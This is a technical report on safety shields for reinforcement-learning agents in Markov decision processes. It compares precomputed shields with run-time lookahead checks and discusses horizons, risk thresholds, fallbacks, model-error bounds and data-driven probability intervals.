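# Precomputed safety shields and run-time lookahead checks for Markov decision processes

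## What a shield does and the two ways to compute one

A shield is a program that stops an autonomous agent from taking actions that are too risky. The agent might be a delivery drone or a warehouse forklift, and it normally has its own job, such as getting packages to the exit quickly. The shield doesn't help with that job. It uses a model of the agent's surroundings to calculate how likely each available action is to lead to harm, and blocks those whose risk exceeds a limit.

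Most research on shields comes out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A designer can penalize unsafe outcomes such as crashes, but the agent may have to crash a few times to learn from the penalties. Even a trained agent acting on its best knowledge is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A shield can give some guarantee of safety, but it requires the model. Because a shield acts only on the actions that the agent proposes, it works as well with a hand-written planner as with a neural network.

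### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. Time moves in discrete steps. In Könighofer and colleagues' drone example, the states are the cells of a city grid and the actions are the four compass directions. A south-west wind blows, so when the drone takes the action "north", it moves one cell north with probability *p*, and the wind pushes it diagonally to the north-east with probability 1 − *p*. Next to a building, that diagonal push causes a collision. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

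A shield is meant to keep the agent out of unsafe states. Rules about timing can also be expressed as unsafe states if the state records enough history. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the rule that a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. If the state includes a count of the seconds since the valve opened, closing the valve too early leads to a state that the designer can mark as unsafe. The same construction works for most requirements of the form "this must never happen".

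A policy is a rule that picks the agent's action in each state. Once the policy is fixed, only chance affects what happens next, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state has a definite value. That value depends on the policy, and the smallest value any policy can achieve matters most in what follows.

The safety model is the MDP used to compute the shield's risks. It is an abstraction of the real system that keeps only what is relevant to safety. For the drone, it includes position and wind but not the temperature or the address on the package. The agent may well learn or plan on a far more detailed model.

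### Offering a list or overriding a choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from at each step. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is not allowed. Alshiekh and colleagues described both, calling them preemptive and post-posed shielding.

Pre-shields and post-shields put the same limit on any single action, but they differ in who picks the substitute and how much work it takes to connect the shield to the agent. A pre-shield needs an agent that can accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, and several standard learning algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield fits almost any agent, but someone has to decide which action it substitutes. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) leaves this to the user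 and mentions a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the allowed action that the agent rates highest. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first that is allowed.

Overriding can also mislead a learning agent. If the agent proposes "fast", the shield executes "slow" and the agent credits the resulting reward to "fast", it learns something false about "fast". Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the reward to the action the shield executed.

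Evidence suggests that an agent trained behind a shield is not safe enough to run without one, so the shield has to stay on during operation. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) compared agents trained with and without shields on a two-player version of the game Snake. In most experiments, the agents trained with a shield behaved less safely after it was removed than the agents that had never had one. An agent that has never experienced the bad outcomes has had little chance to learn to avoid them.

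### State risk and action risk

The shield needs a number for each action, and two quantities, defined in terms of each other, supply it. The state risk $V_h(s)$ is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps of state $s$ that any policy can achieve. The action risk $Q_h(s,a)$ is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps if the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ and the safest actions follow. The number $h$ is the horizon. For a state that is not itself unsafe and any $h \geq 1$:

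$$V_h(s) = \min_a Q_h(s,a), \qquad Q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h-1}(s')$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. The action risk is the average of the state risks one step later, weighted by how likely each next state is. An unsafe state has $V = 1$ at every horizon, since the harm has already happened, and every other state has $V_0 = 0$, since nothing can go wrong in zero steps. A program starts from $V_0$, computes $V_1$ for the states it needs, then $V_2$, and so on up to the chosen horizon. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the time this takes grows only linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. The main difficulty is the number of states. $V(s)$ and $Q(s,a)$ without a subscript have no step limit.

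Action risk measures how much one action reduces safety, assuming that the agent takes the safest possible actions afterwards. The real agent will go on pursuing its own goal, so action risk doesn't predict what will happen to it.

### The Road example

The following example was made up for this report. A robot is in a state called Road, where it has three actions. "Slow" keeps it on Road without risk. "Fast" keeps it on Road with probability 0.998 and crashes it with probability 0.002. "Shortcut" takes it into a passage with three states, P1, P2 and P3, where it can only move forward. From P3 it crashes with probability 0.2 and otherwise returns to Road. The crash is the only unsafe state.

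"Slow" leads back to Road, where the robot can choose "slow" again, so "slow" has an action risk of 0 at every horizon, and Road has a state risk of 0. "Fast" has an action risk of 0.998 × 0 + 0.002 × 1 = 0.002 at every horizon of one step or more, because the safest continuation after a single fast step is to choose "slow" forever.

"Shortcut" depends on the horizon. The robot needs one step to enter P1, a second to reach P2, a third to reach P3, and only the fourth step can crash it. With $h = 3$ the recursion gives

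$$Q_3(\text{Road}, \text{shortcut}) = V_2(\text{P1}) = V_1(\text{P2}) = V_0(\text{P3}) = 0,$$

and with $h = 4$ it gives

$$Q_4(\text{Road}, \text{shortcut}) = V_3(\text{P1}) = V_2(\text{P2}) = V_1(\text{P3}) = 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2.$$

| Action on Road | Action risk, h = 3 | Action risk, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| slow | 0 | 0 |
| fast | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| shortcut | 0 | 0.2 |

Increasing the horizon from $h = 3$ to $h = 4$ raises the shortcut's computed risk from zero to a hundred times that of "fast". Longer horizons don't change the result. The computation at $h = 3$ is correct in that no crash can happen within three steps, but a crash on this road can happen later than that. Once the robot is in P1, a three-step horizon gives the right risk, 0.2, but the passage is one-way, so the robot can no longer turn back.

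Definitions of the horizon can also differ by one step. Pranger and Könighofer count the action itself as the first of the $h$ steps, as the recursion above does. Könighofer and colleagues call an action safe if the minimal risk within $h$ steps *after taking it* is small enough. Read literally, this starts the count one step later, so a horizon of 3 would catch the shortcut. Two shields "with horizon 10" may therefore look ahead a different number of steps, depending on where each one starts counting.

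Dropping the step limit would work well on Road, since $V(\text{Road}) = 0$ and the unlimited action risks equal the values for $h = 4$. But this depends on Road having an action with no risk. If "slow" crashed the robot once in ten thousand steps, every policy would eventually crash it. All three unlimited action risks would then be 1, so we could no longer use them to distinguish a careful action from a reckless one. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, give this as a reason for using a finite horizon, and add that the errors of an approximate model accumulate as the horizon grows. Könighofer and colleagues consider the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure needs to be natural choices for $h$.

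A shield could also estimate risk more cautiously by assuming that the worst actions follow instead of the safest. Jansen and colleagues warn that the resulting shield may be too restrictive, or may leave the agent with no allowed action. In Road with $h = 5$, even "slow" would have a risk of 0.2, because the robot could take the shortcut on the next step. Any limit below 0.2 would then forbid all three actions.

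### Thresholds and the fallback

A rule has to turn the risk numbers into decisions, and two are in common use. An absolute threshold allows an action if its action risk is at most a fixed number ε:

$$Q_h(s,a) \leq \varepsilon$$

A relative threshold, which Jansen and colleagues introduced for their shield, compares each action with the safest one in the same state. It allows an action if

$$\delta \cdot Q_h(s,a) \leq V_h(s),$$

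where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions survive, with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing, and with δ = 0.5 an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

The notation is easy to misread. A larger ε makes a shield more permissive, while a larger δ makes it stricter, and Pranger and Könighofer write δ for what is ε here. In their introduction, Jansen and colleagues describe a shield that blocks an action if it increases the risk by more than δ over the safest option. This sounds like a limit on the action's excess risk, $Q_h - V_h$, but their formal definition is the ratio given above. The two rules can disagree. If the safest action has a risk of 0.3 and another has 0.38, a difference limit of 0.1 allows the second, while a relative threshold with δ = 0.9 blocks it.

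In some states every action is risky, and a fixed ε would block them all when the agent most needs to act. A relative threshold always allows at least the safest action, because it compares each action's risk with that of the safest one. However, it doesn't limit the absolute risk of the actions it allows. If the safest action has a risk of 0.3, δ = 0.5 also allows an action with a risk of 0.6.

The rule is also harsh when risks are low, as Road shows. The safest action there has a risk of 0, so the condition becomes δ · $Q_h$ ≤ 0, and only actions with a computed risk of 0 can pass, for any δ above 0. At $h = 4$ the robot must always go slowly. At $h = 3$ the result is worse, because the rule blocks "fast", which has a risk of 0.002, and allows the shortcut. An absolute threshold of 0.001 gives the same bad result at $h = 3$. With ε = 0.01, all three actions pass at $h = 3$, and "slow" and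 "fast" pass at $h = 4$, which is probably what a sensible designer would want from a single decision.

An absolute threshold needs a fallback for states in which no action passes. In P3, the robot's only move has a risk of 0.2, so with ε = 0.01 the list of allowed actions is empty. The shield of Pranger and Könighofer then allows the actions with the lowest risk in that state, whatever that risk is. Another option is a predefined manoeuvre such as braking or landing, if the system has one. With either fallback, the agent can still take an action with a risk above 0.01, but only where the model offers no action within the threshold or where the predefined manoeuvre itself exceeds it. A safety claim that gives ε but not the fallback therefore omits what happens in the states that matter most.

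### Where shields come from

In 2015, Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching a shield to a reactive system, a controller that responds to a continuing stream of inputs, to enforce safety properties while it runs. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2017. Their shield is designed for absolute safety. It treats the environment as an opponent that may do anything the model permits, and it blocks every action after which that opponent could force an unsafe state. The 2018 version of their paper gives the example of a 100-litre water tank. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres a second can flow in and possibly nothing flows out. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, so six litres may arrive before it can close. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

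This works for tanks, but not where the worst case can't be ruled out, as with a drone flying among others that may behave erratically. If every action could end in a collision, a shield that requires absolute safety would block them all. Jansen and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a probability in a paper they first circulated in 2018, and tested the method on the arcade game Pac-Man and on warehouse robots. A conference version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, followed in 2020. Bouton and colleagues report that they had developed a similar approach independently.

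Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues introduced the lookahead check in December 2020, in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*. They argued that analysing every combination of state and action in advance takes enormous amounts of time and memory, so they did the analysis at run time instead and tested this on the game Snake. They called the method online shielding, but that name now also covers a different technique, in which a shield is extended between training episodes, so "lookahead check" is less ambiguous.

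### The two designs

With a precomputed shield, the designer runs the computationally demanding recursion once, before deployment, for all relevant states and stores the results. During operation, the shield translates the agent's latest observation into a state of the safety model, looks up the action risks for that state and applies the threshold. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the designer supplies the model, a query such as the minimal probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and a threshold such as 0.05. If the table stores the risks and not just which actions are allowed, the operator can change the threshold later without rerunning the recursion. On Road, the whole table for $h = 4$ contains three numbers, plus one for each state of the passage.

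A lookahead check runs during operation and stores no such table. It builds a small MDP from the states the system could reach within the next $h$ steps, computes the risk of each available action in that MDP and applies the threshold. Könighofer and colleagues had in mind a robot that makes decisions only at the ends of corridors. While the robot drives down one corridor, the program computes the risks of the choices at the next junction. Because the check analyses only the decisions that come up, it can handle models far too large to analyse in full, but it has to finish in time. In their 2022 extension, Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no worst-case computation time, and they restrict it to settings where the agent can, for example, wait if the result is late. The fallback therefore has to cover a missing result as well as an empty list.

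Given the same safety model, state and horizon, an exact table and an exact lookahead return the same $Q_h(s,a)$, so neither design is inherently safer. For example, a table computed for $h = 3$ misses the shortcut, just as a three-step lookahead does. The designs differ in what they can feasibly compute and when they compute it, which affects storage, the fidelity of the model, and the bound they provide over a whole run.

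Storage is mainly a problem for precomputed shields. The table needs an entry for every relevant pair of state and action, and the number of states multiplies with each thing the model tracks. One robot on a floor of 100 cells has 100 possible positions. With three other vehicles, there are 100 million combinations of positions, even without modelling speed or direction. A lookahead check avoids the table but requires computation at each decision, which in practice limits how far ahead it can look.

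Fidelity is how well the safety model matches the real system. Both designs compute risk from a model, so errors in the model affect both. If the action "fast" crashes the robot with probability 0.02 but the probability in the model is 0.002, both designs approve the action at ε = 0.01 and underestimate its risk by a factor of ten. The models can differ in age and detail. The designer of a precomputed shield fixes the model before deployment and may have to coarsen it to keep the table manageable. A lookahead check can start from current sensor readings, including a vehicle that wasn't there last week, if it has a reasonable model of how that vehicle moves.

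An operator or regulator usually wants an upper bound on the probability that the system reaches an unsafe state at any time during a run. The threshold doesn't provide this bound in either design, since a robot that chooses "fast" at every step passes a limit of 0.01 each time while its total risk keeps growing. To get the bound, the designer has to add something to the shield, and the options depend on whether the shield's risk values extend to the end of the run or only a few steps ahead.

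## Building the safety model and measuring how far it can be trusted

A shield's risk values are only as accurate as the safety model used to compute them. Könighofer and colleagues list obtaining a reliable model as an open problem in shielding. A designer can still bound the model's error, and the tightness of the bounds depends on how each part of the model was obtained.

### Removing features and modelling other agents

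The easiest reduction is to leave out features that have no effect on safety. In the Pac-Man experiments of Jansen and colleagues, the player collects dots, so a complete model has to record which dots are left. The safety model keeps only the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and whose turn it is. In one maze, this reduced the number of states from about 10^50 to 10^12.

Dropping a feature doesn't make the safety model less accurate as long as the feature affects neither which states are unsafe nor how the remaining features change. The second condition is easier to get wrong. A package's address doesn't affect a drone's flight, but its weight might, because wind could push a lighter drone further. In Pac-Man, the dots would matter if the ghosts tended to guard the last few. Pac-Man's own route does depend on the dots, but the risk values are calculated as if he makes the safest moves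 after the one being evaluated, and those moves are the same with or without dots.

The model also needs probabilities for what other agents will do. Jansen and colleagues estimated these by watching ghosts and forklifts in small practice arenas and counting their moves. Counting separately for every combination of positions would take too much data, so they divided the surroundings into zones relative to the other agent, such as near or far and north or south. For example, if a ghost reached a certain junction 40 times with Pac-Man near and to its north, and turned left 30 of those times, the model assigns a probability of 0.75 to a left turn in that situation.

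Using zones assumes that the ghost reacts the same way to every position within a zone. Raw counts also give a probability of zero to anything that didn't happen in the data. A move that a ghost makes 7% of the time has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 40 observations, and the shield would then treat it as impossible.

A safety model can also be built from written rules instead of counts from recorded data. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) modelled the other car at an intersection with a rule-based driving policy and added random noise to its acceleration, with a standard deviation of 2 m/s². New cars and pedestrians could appear at every time step with a constant probability. Such rules can cover behaviour that nobody has recorded, but the modeller has to justify the noise level.

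### Grouping states

Positions and speeds are continuous, but the recursion needs a finite list of states, so most safety models merge many real situations into each state. Bouton and colleagues used steps of 2 metres for position and 2 metres per second for speed. This gave about 23 million states for one self-driving car, one other car and one pedestrian.

Grouping keeps the risk values exact under two conditions. Each group must contain only safe states or only unsafe ones, and for every action, all states in a group must have the same probability of moving into each group. Computer scientists call such a grouping a probabilistic bisimulation. It works because all safe states start with $V_0 = 0$, and the recursion keeps risks equal within each group. If they are equal at horizon $h-1$, each action's risk at horizon $h$ is the same weighted average for every state in a group, so the states'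 risks are equal again. For example, two lanes of a warehouse aisle with the same surface and traffic could share a state.

Usually the probabilities within a group differ a little. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, bounded the error this causes. They worked with Markov chains, which are MDPs without a choice of action, and noted that the results carry over to MDPs if the conditions hold for every action. If any two states in a group differ by at most η in their probability of moving into any collection of groups, replacing the group with one representative state changes the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps by at most $1-(1-\eta)^k$, which is never more than $k\eta$. They tested this on a toy weather model, dividing humidity into 1,000 bands. The grouped model gave a probability of 0.3654 for two consecutive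 rainy days within the next three. The exact value was 0.3658, so the error was much smaller than the bound of a few thousandths.

The condition must hold for the two most different states in a group, not just for neighbours. Bian and Abate construct a row of states in which the first always leads to an unsafe state, the last never does, and each differs only slightly from the next. A looser definition of similarity, found in some earlier papers, treats the whole row as one block. Under that definition, a starting state that leads to the first state in the row and one that leads to the last count as similar at any tolerance, although their two-step risks are 1 and 0. A designer who merges grid cells because each resembles the next can make the same mistake.

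Averaging the crash probability over a group of merged states doesn't guarantee safety in each state either. Suppose the model merges the dry half and the wet half of an aisle, and "fast" crashes the robot with probability 0 on the dry half and 0.016 on the wet half. The average is 0.008, so with ε = 0.01 the shield allows "fast" even on the wet half.

Even when the states in a group differ this much, the designer can compute a bound that does not understate the risk by treating the grouped model as a game. The robot picks the action, and an opponent picks which real state within the group the robot is in. In the aisle, the opponent picks the wet half, so the computed risk is 0.016 and the shield blocks "fast". *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (2011) sets out four such games, one of which gives an upper bound on the lowest achievable probability of reaching a state. A shield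 needs this one, because a risk value that is too low can let a dangerous action through. Storm, a program for computing probabilities in MDPs, automates the approach and refines the groups until the bounds are close enough. According to *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), Storm keeps the robot's choices separate from the opponent's because merging them makes the bounds very loose.

### How errors grow with the horizon

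The same arithmetic applies to errors from any other source, such as bad estimates or a changed environment. The error is usually measured by total variation, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any set of next states. If the real probability that "fast" crashes the robot is 0.007 and the modelled probability is 0.002, the total variation is 0.005. Let η now be the largest total variation, over all states and actions, between the real and modelled distributions.

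Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a short proof of how such errors build up. Run the same policy in the real system and in the model, starting from the same state. After one step, the two distributions over states overlap by at least $1-\eta$. Each further step preserves at least a fraction $1-\eta$ of the overlap, so after $h$ steps at least $(1-\eta)^h$ is left. Only the part that no longer overlaps can make the two risks differ. If no policy's risk is off by more than this, the lowest risk isn't either, so with $\hat V_h$ for the model's state risk,

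$$|V_h(s) - \hat V_h(s)| \leq 1-(1-\eta)^h \leq h\eta.$$

The same bound holds for action risk. For η = 0.005 it gives:

| Horizon | hη | 1 − (1 − η)^h |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| 1000 | 5 | 0.993 |

At 1,000 steps the simple bound is 5, which is useless because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) therefore states the bound as the smaller of 1 and hη. The sharper formula hardly helps. Even at ten steps, the error can be about five times as large as a threshold of ε = 0.01, so an action with a computed risk of 0.01 might have a true risk of 0.059. To keep the error below 0.001 over ten steps, the designer would need an η of about 0.0001.

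The bound can't be improved in general. If a robot on some road crashes with probability 0.005 at every step and the model has no crashes there, the risk computed from the model is 0 at every horizon. The true risk is 0.049 over ten steps and 0.993 over a thousand. Most real errors are less harmful, because many affect states far from any danger and some overstate the risk.

Without a step limit, even a tiny η can make the model's estimate of risk badly wrong. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) traces large differences in risk without a step limit to pairs of states that count as similar although one can reach the target state and the other can't. Lobel and Parr, like many authors, measure error by the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation. Anyone who takes a model's error from one paper and the formula from another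 should check which measure each uses.

### Estimating probability ranges from data

A single η for the whole model is crude, since the data may be plentiful in one place and scarce in another. An interval MDP gives each transition probability its own range. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build one from recorded data. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. If the data contain $n$ observations of action $a$ in state $s$, each range extends on either side of the estimate by

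$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_T = \frac{\delta}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of transitions in the model and δ is the probability of error that the designer accepts for the model as a whole.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a frequency from $n$ independent observations differs from the true probability by more than $w$ is at most $2e^{-2nw^2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta_T$ and solving for $w$ gives the formula for the half-width. The probability that at least one of the $m$ ranges fails to contain its true probability is at most the sum of the individual bounds, which is δ. The true MDP therefore lies within all the ranges with probability at least 1 − δ.

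Solving for $n$ gives the amount of data needed. For a half-width of 0.01, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 transitions,

$$n = \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2w^2} = \frac{\ln(400{,}000)}{0.0002} \approx 64{,}500$$

observations for each pair of state and action. If every pair has two possible outcomes, there are 5,000 pairs and the total is over 320 million observations. The number of transitions has little effect, because it enters through a logarithm. A model with a million transitions needs about 87,500 observations per pair. Precision is expensive, since halving the width takes four times the data.

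Even 64,500 observations would not be enough for the shield to allow "fast" on the Road of the earlier example. If the observed crash frequency is 0.002, the range extends up to 0.012, so a shield that uses the upper end with ε = 0.01 blocks the action. Galesloot and colleagues chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity and note that other statistical methods may give tighter ranges. For rare events such as crashes, the ranges can be much tighter, because the width of Hoeffding's range does not depend on how rare the event is.

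Implementation details can undermine the guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality gives the stated confidence for a range centred on the raw frequency. Galesloot and colleagues use a smoothed estimate instead, as does a related paper, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026). The second paper also prints the half-width without the square root, which would give 0.0001 instead of the correct 0.01 in the calculation above. No range helps with a transition that the designer wrongly believed to be impossible.

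### Reading a range cautiously or hopefully

To compute risk on an interval MDP, the program has to choose a probability from each range. For the worst case, it chooses the values that make the risk highest, subject to the probabilities of all outcomes adding up to 1:

$$\overline Q_h(s,a) = \max_{P}\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\overline V_{h-1}(s'), \qquad \overline V_h(s) = \min_a \overline Q_h(s,a).$$

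The best-case calculation replaces the maximum over $P$ with a minimum. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk lies between 10% and 30%, where the application tolerates 20%. A shield that uses the worst case, which they call robust, blocks the action because the risk could be 30%, while an optimistic shield uses the 10% and allows it.

Only the robust shield supports a safety claim, and the claim has to include the probability δ that the ranges are wrong. But while the agent is still learning, a robust shield can block an action because its range is wide, and the range then stays wide because the agent never tries the action. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent choose a random action in 5% of steps, including actions that the shield forbids. The shield doesn't protect the agent in those steps, so this method is unsuitable for training where a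 single crash is unacceptable.

### Experiments with shields learned from data

Brorholt and colleagues tested their adaptive shield in five simulated environments with between 202 and 2,000 states. They ran 21 configurations 100 times each. By default, the program re-estimated the probability ranges and rebuilt the shield every 1,000 episodes, with a risk limit of 5% and a horizon of 100 steps. For comparison, they trained an agent without a shield and one whose shield used the true probabilities. In most environments, the agent with the adaptive shield had about as many safety violations during training as the one whose shield used the true probabilities.

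The horizon made a large difference in two environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. In "gravity", the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in. The table shows the final policy's average reward and its probability of producing an unsafe episode.

| Horizon | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
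|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, a horizon of 75 performed as badly as a horizon of 6, for much the same reason that a three-step horizon misses the shortcut on Road. A longer horizon catches such delayed dangers but also gives model errors more steps to accumulate. With worst-case ranges, those errors cause extra caution, which may explain part of the lost reward in "gravity".

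The robust shield was not always safer. In a simulation of aircraft collision avoidance, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes under the default settings. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent visits profitable states more often, which narrows the ranges for those states and makes them look safer than unexplored alternatives that may be better. The shield then keeps the agent on the familiar route. In this environment, the shield also relied mostly on its fallback, which allows actions close to the safest one when no action meets the limit.

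Updating the shield more often didn't reliably help either. Rebuilding it every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 cut unsafe episodes in "gravity" from 8.2% to 0.0%, but the average reward there fell from 12.92 to −2.32. In the aircraft simulation, the same change raised unsafe episodes from 7.0% to 12.9%. These results come from an estimation method that has no statistical guarantee. The method based on Hoeffding's inequality has one, but its ranges sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. A guarantee for all of training would also require dividing δ among the rebuilds or using ranges designed for repeated updating.

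Galesloot and colleagues avoid that complication by using a fixed dataset that an existing policy collected. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action their shield allows has a true risk within the limit, again assuming that the agent takes the safest actions afterwards. The proof requires every state to have at least one action that meets the limit in the worst case.

They tested the shield on four benchmarks: randomly generated MDPs (50 states), a boat near a waterfall (26 states), a slippery frozen lake (64 states) and a simplified Pac-Man (about 118,000 states). They ran each experiment 1,000 times with δ = 0.1 and reported the average result of all runs and of the worst ten. Two existing learning methods did better with the shield when data were scarce, and about equally well with or without it when data were plentiful. The largest gain was in Pac-Man, where the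 average of the worst ten shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size.

These scores are rewards, so they measure safety only indirectly. In all four benchmarks, a negative average score means that the policy sometimes reaches an unsafe state, but a positive score doesn't rule this out. The theorem also may not cover much of the Pac-Man result. The risk limit there was 1%, and by the formula above, a state-action pair with any dangerous outcome would need tens of thousands of observations before its worst-case risk could fall that low. Where no action meets the limit, the shield falls back on the actions closest to it, and the theorem no longer applies. The gain is still real, but much of it probably comes from how the fallback ranks actions.

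More data also narrows the ranges, which lowers the worst-case risk and lets more actions pass a fixed limit. In the experiments, the shielded version of the original policy got worse on some benchmarks as the dataset grew. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen the limits to suit small datasets and had trouble finding one that worked for all sizes.

### Several other agents at once

When many other agents are nearby, designers often compute the risk from each one separately and combine the results. Bouton and colleagues solved the case of one car and one pedestrian, then extended it to busier scenes in a similar way. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a driving system that creates one shield per pedestrian and allows only actions that every shield accepts. Jansen and colleagues treated collisions with different ghosts as independent events. For two ghosts with risks $r_1$ and $r_2$,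 this gives a combined risk of $r_1 + r_2 - r_1r_2$.

The shortcut can fail completely, as a made-up example shows. A robot stands in a long corridor with a pursuer two cells away on each side. In each step, the robot moves one cell or stays put, and then each pursuer moves one cell towards it. Sharing a cell with a pursuer is unsafe. With only the left pursuer, the robot could walk right forever at the same speed, so its risk would be 0. The same holds for the right pursuer alone, since the robot could walk left. With both present, the pursuers catch the robot within two steps whatever it does.

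| Robot's action | Risk, left pursuer only | Risk, right pursuer only | Combined by formula | True joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| move left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| move right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both separate shields accept "stay", and the formula gives it a risk of 0. Once the robot has stayed, with a pursuer on each side of it, the shields no longer have any action in common. The calculation fails because each separate risk is based on its own safest continuation, and one requires the robot to keep walking right while the other requires it to keep walking left.

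*Decomposition methods for optimized collision avoidance with multiple threats* (2011) describes this problem in aviation, where a manoeuvre that avoids one aircraft may create a conflict with another. Treating the ghosts independently may also have affected the Pac-Man results of Jansen and colleagues. With three ghosts, the shield raised the share of games won only from 1% to 7%, and with four ghosts the agent won none with or without it. They observe that a ten-step shield can't protect Pac-Man from encirclement for long enough, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the short horizon from that of treating the ghosts independently.

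The largest of the separate risks is a lower bound on the joint risk. For an upper bound, the designer can fix a single continuation, such as braking and staying put, and add up the probabilities of colliding with each agent under it. This sum is an upper bound even if the agents' movements are correlated, as long as each agent's model stays correct when the others are present. In the corridor, staying put gives a collision probability of 1 for each agent, so the designer at least learns that this continuation offers no protection. Braking also helps the driving system in *Towards Responsible AI*. Its behaviour is undefined when the separate shields have no action in common, but this never happened in the experiments because hard braking is typically safe at low speeds.

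### Correcting the model during operation

When new data change a transition probability, a lookahead check can use the new value at the next decision, but the designer of a precomputed shield has to rerun the recursion, at least for every state whose risk depends on that transition. Brorholt and colleagues found that re-estimating the model and rebuilding the shield took the most computation in their method, even with at most 2,000 states.

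Updating the model quickly does not make it reliable if there is little data. After 40 observations, in a model with 10,000 transitions and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a confidence interval with a half-width of 0.40. A robust lookahead check would then block almost any action with a dangerous outcome, while a check that used the raw frequency would depend on an unreliable estimate.

A lookahead check can also put both pursuers into one small model, because it starts from their observed positions and needs only the cells they and the robot could reach within the horizon. A precomputed table covering every combination of their positions is much larger, so designers may be tempted to use a separate table for each pursuer. In the corridor, a joint lookahead of two steps computes the true risk of 1, but by then the robot has no way out. If the corridor has a side door, the check must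 look far enough ahead to detect the trap while the robot can still reach the door.

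## Computing and storing a shield before deployment

A lookahead check only has to consider states near the agent. To precompute a shield, the designer must run the recursion for every state in the safety model and then fit the results into the memory of a drone or forklift.

### The recursion over all states

The standard algorithm is value iteration. The program keeps an array with one number per state, which initially holds $V_0$. In each pass, it applies the recursion to every state and writes the new state risks into a second array, so after $k$ passes it has $V_k$. For a shield with horizon $h$, the program makes $h-1$ passes, then saves the action risks $Q_h(s,a)$ in one more pass.

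Risk spreads backwards from the unsafe states by one step per pass, so the danger of the shortcut on Road shows up only in the fourth pass.

Each pass takes one multiplication per transition (a combination of state, action and possible next state). With a million states, four actions and three possible next states for each action, a pass takes 12 million multiplications, and a horizon of 100 takes 1.2 billion. An ordinary computer can do this in seconds. A billion states take a thousand times as long, which means hours.

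Some programs save memory by overwriting a single array instead of keeping two. The update for a state may then use values already updated in the same pass, so after $h$ passes the results can cover more than $h$ steps. They lie between $V_h$ and the unlimited risk $V$. A shield that uses them is cautious enough, but its values are not the $h$-step risks, though its documentation may describe them that way.

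One table is enough if the shield always looks the same number of steps ahead. If $h$ is instead the number of steps left in a mission, the risks change as the mission goes on, so the program has to save a separate table for each value of $h$. A 100-step mission therefore takes 100 times the memory. Shields that also take past risks into account can need even more.

### Risk with no step limit

For $V(s)$, the risk with no step limit, the designer doesn't know in advance how many passes to make. The usual approach is to stop when the numbers hardly change, for example when no state's risk rises by more than $10^{-6}$ in a pass. Most probabilistic model checkers, the programs that compute such probabilities, use value iteration, and *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) gives scalability and performance as the reasons. But each pass yields only the risk within a finite number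 of steps, so the result is a lower bound on the true risk, and it can be far below the true risk even if the last pass hardly changed it.

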